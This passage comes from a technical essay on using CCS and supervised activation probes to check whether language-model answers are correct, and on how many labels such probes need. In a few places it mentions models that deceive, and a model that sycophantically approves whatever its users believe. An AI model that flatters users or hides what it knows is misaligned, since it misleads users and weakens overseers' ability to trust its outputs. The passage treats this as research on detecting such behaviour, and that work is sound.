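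Each type of disagreement calls for a different response. In cases of confabulation, the probe's uncertainty is a reason to discard the answer. In cases of heterogeneity, it makes sense to use whichever source is more accurate on that kind of question. The probe's answer should replace a confident model's answer only in cases of "deception".

Confabulation and heterogeneity can produce identical scores. Suppose the model gives yes a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.45. This is confabulation if the correct answer is no, and heterogeneity if the correct answer is yes, since the model then does better than the probe on this question. An equal average of the two gives yes a probability of 0.675, so the combined answer is yes, which is correct only in the second case.

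With labels, a user can find out which case is more common, and Liu and colleagues used labels to set the weights in the average described earlier. A user without labels can't do this. Giving a CCS probe equal weight in the average would be hard to justify, because CCS training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 whether or not they are right. It is safer to discard every answer on which the two signals disagree or either is unsure, but this loses right answers in the heterogeneous cases.

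Fine-tuning a model on labelled questions sometimes gives more accurate answers than training a probe on them. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the supervised probe's on science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

### How few labels a supervised probe needs

Supervised probes don't always need thousands of labels, which weakens the case for CCS. Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction from 50 labelled questions by subtracting the mean activations of one class from those of the other. It classified answers as right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.693, well above their token-probability baseline, and needed only one dot product per answer. As described earlier, the same approach did worse than the model's output on general knowledge, so a small labelled set doesn't guarantee an advantage.

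Even fewer examples may be enough when one class is rare and the other is plentiful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) trained probes to detect spam or dishonest answers from 1 to 10 examples of them. Using 1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers, instead of equal numbers of each class, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. Doubling the number of spam examples with variations written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but writing 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse.

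Larger models often needed fewer examples, which is encouraging for future use. But Tyagi and Heimersheim tested spam and dishonesty, and included only cases where the model already knew the answer. It may take more examples to detect answers that are wrong because the model lacks the information. Their method also assumes someone can confirm that the hundreds of ordinary examples are ordinary.

A user who wants a guaranteed error rate needs labels anyway. Showing that a filter's error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 labelled answers, about six times as many as Armstrong and colleagues used to find their direction. Someone who can label that many can label a separate set of 50 to train a supervised probe, so training without labels saves little labelling.

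How well a probe works depends on which questions its training labels come from. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes transfer between datasets as a continuing problem. It proposes balancing the training labels so that the answer text alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, which stops the probe from learning which answers merely look wrong. Balancing the data this way is possible only with labels.

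### When an unsupervised probe still has a use

Two conditions together make a case for CCS. The first is that the model's outputs are suspect, for instance because the prompt contains false claims or training rewarded answers people like over true ones. Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence may then all support the same false answer. Internal Coherence Maximization needs no labeled data but has the same weakness, since it builds its labels from the model's own predictions.

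The second condition is that nobody has trustworthy labels for the questions that matter, and labels from easier questions don't transfer to them. If they do transfer, a supervised probe is the better choice. In the experiments on quirky models, supervised probes trained on easy questions did better than CCS on hard ones.

Both conditions hold, for example, for a model that checks long technical arguments and has learned to approve whatever its users seem to believe. Its confidence doesn't indicate whether an argument is sound, and experts may disagree about the hardest cases. A CCS probe trained on those arguments might pick up something that doesn't show in the output. It might equally pick up the users' beliefs, so the distractor test described earlier matters most here.

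CCS ranked answers weakly in OpenHalDet, so its most defensible use in such a case is to choose which answers people should examine first. If the probe's output contradicts a confident answer, an expert can check the argument again. A false alarm then takes some of the expert's time, whereas accepting answers automatically based on the same score would let through every error that the probe shares with the model.
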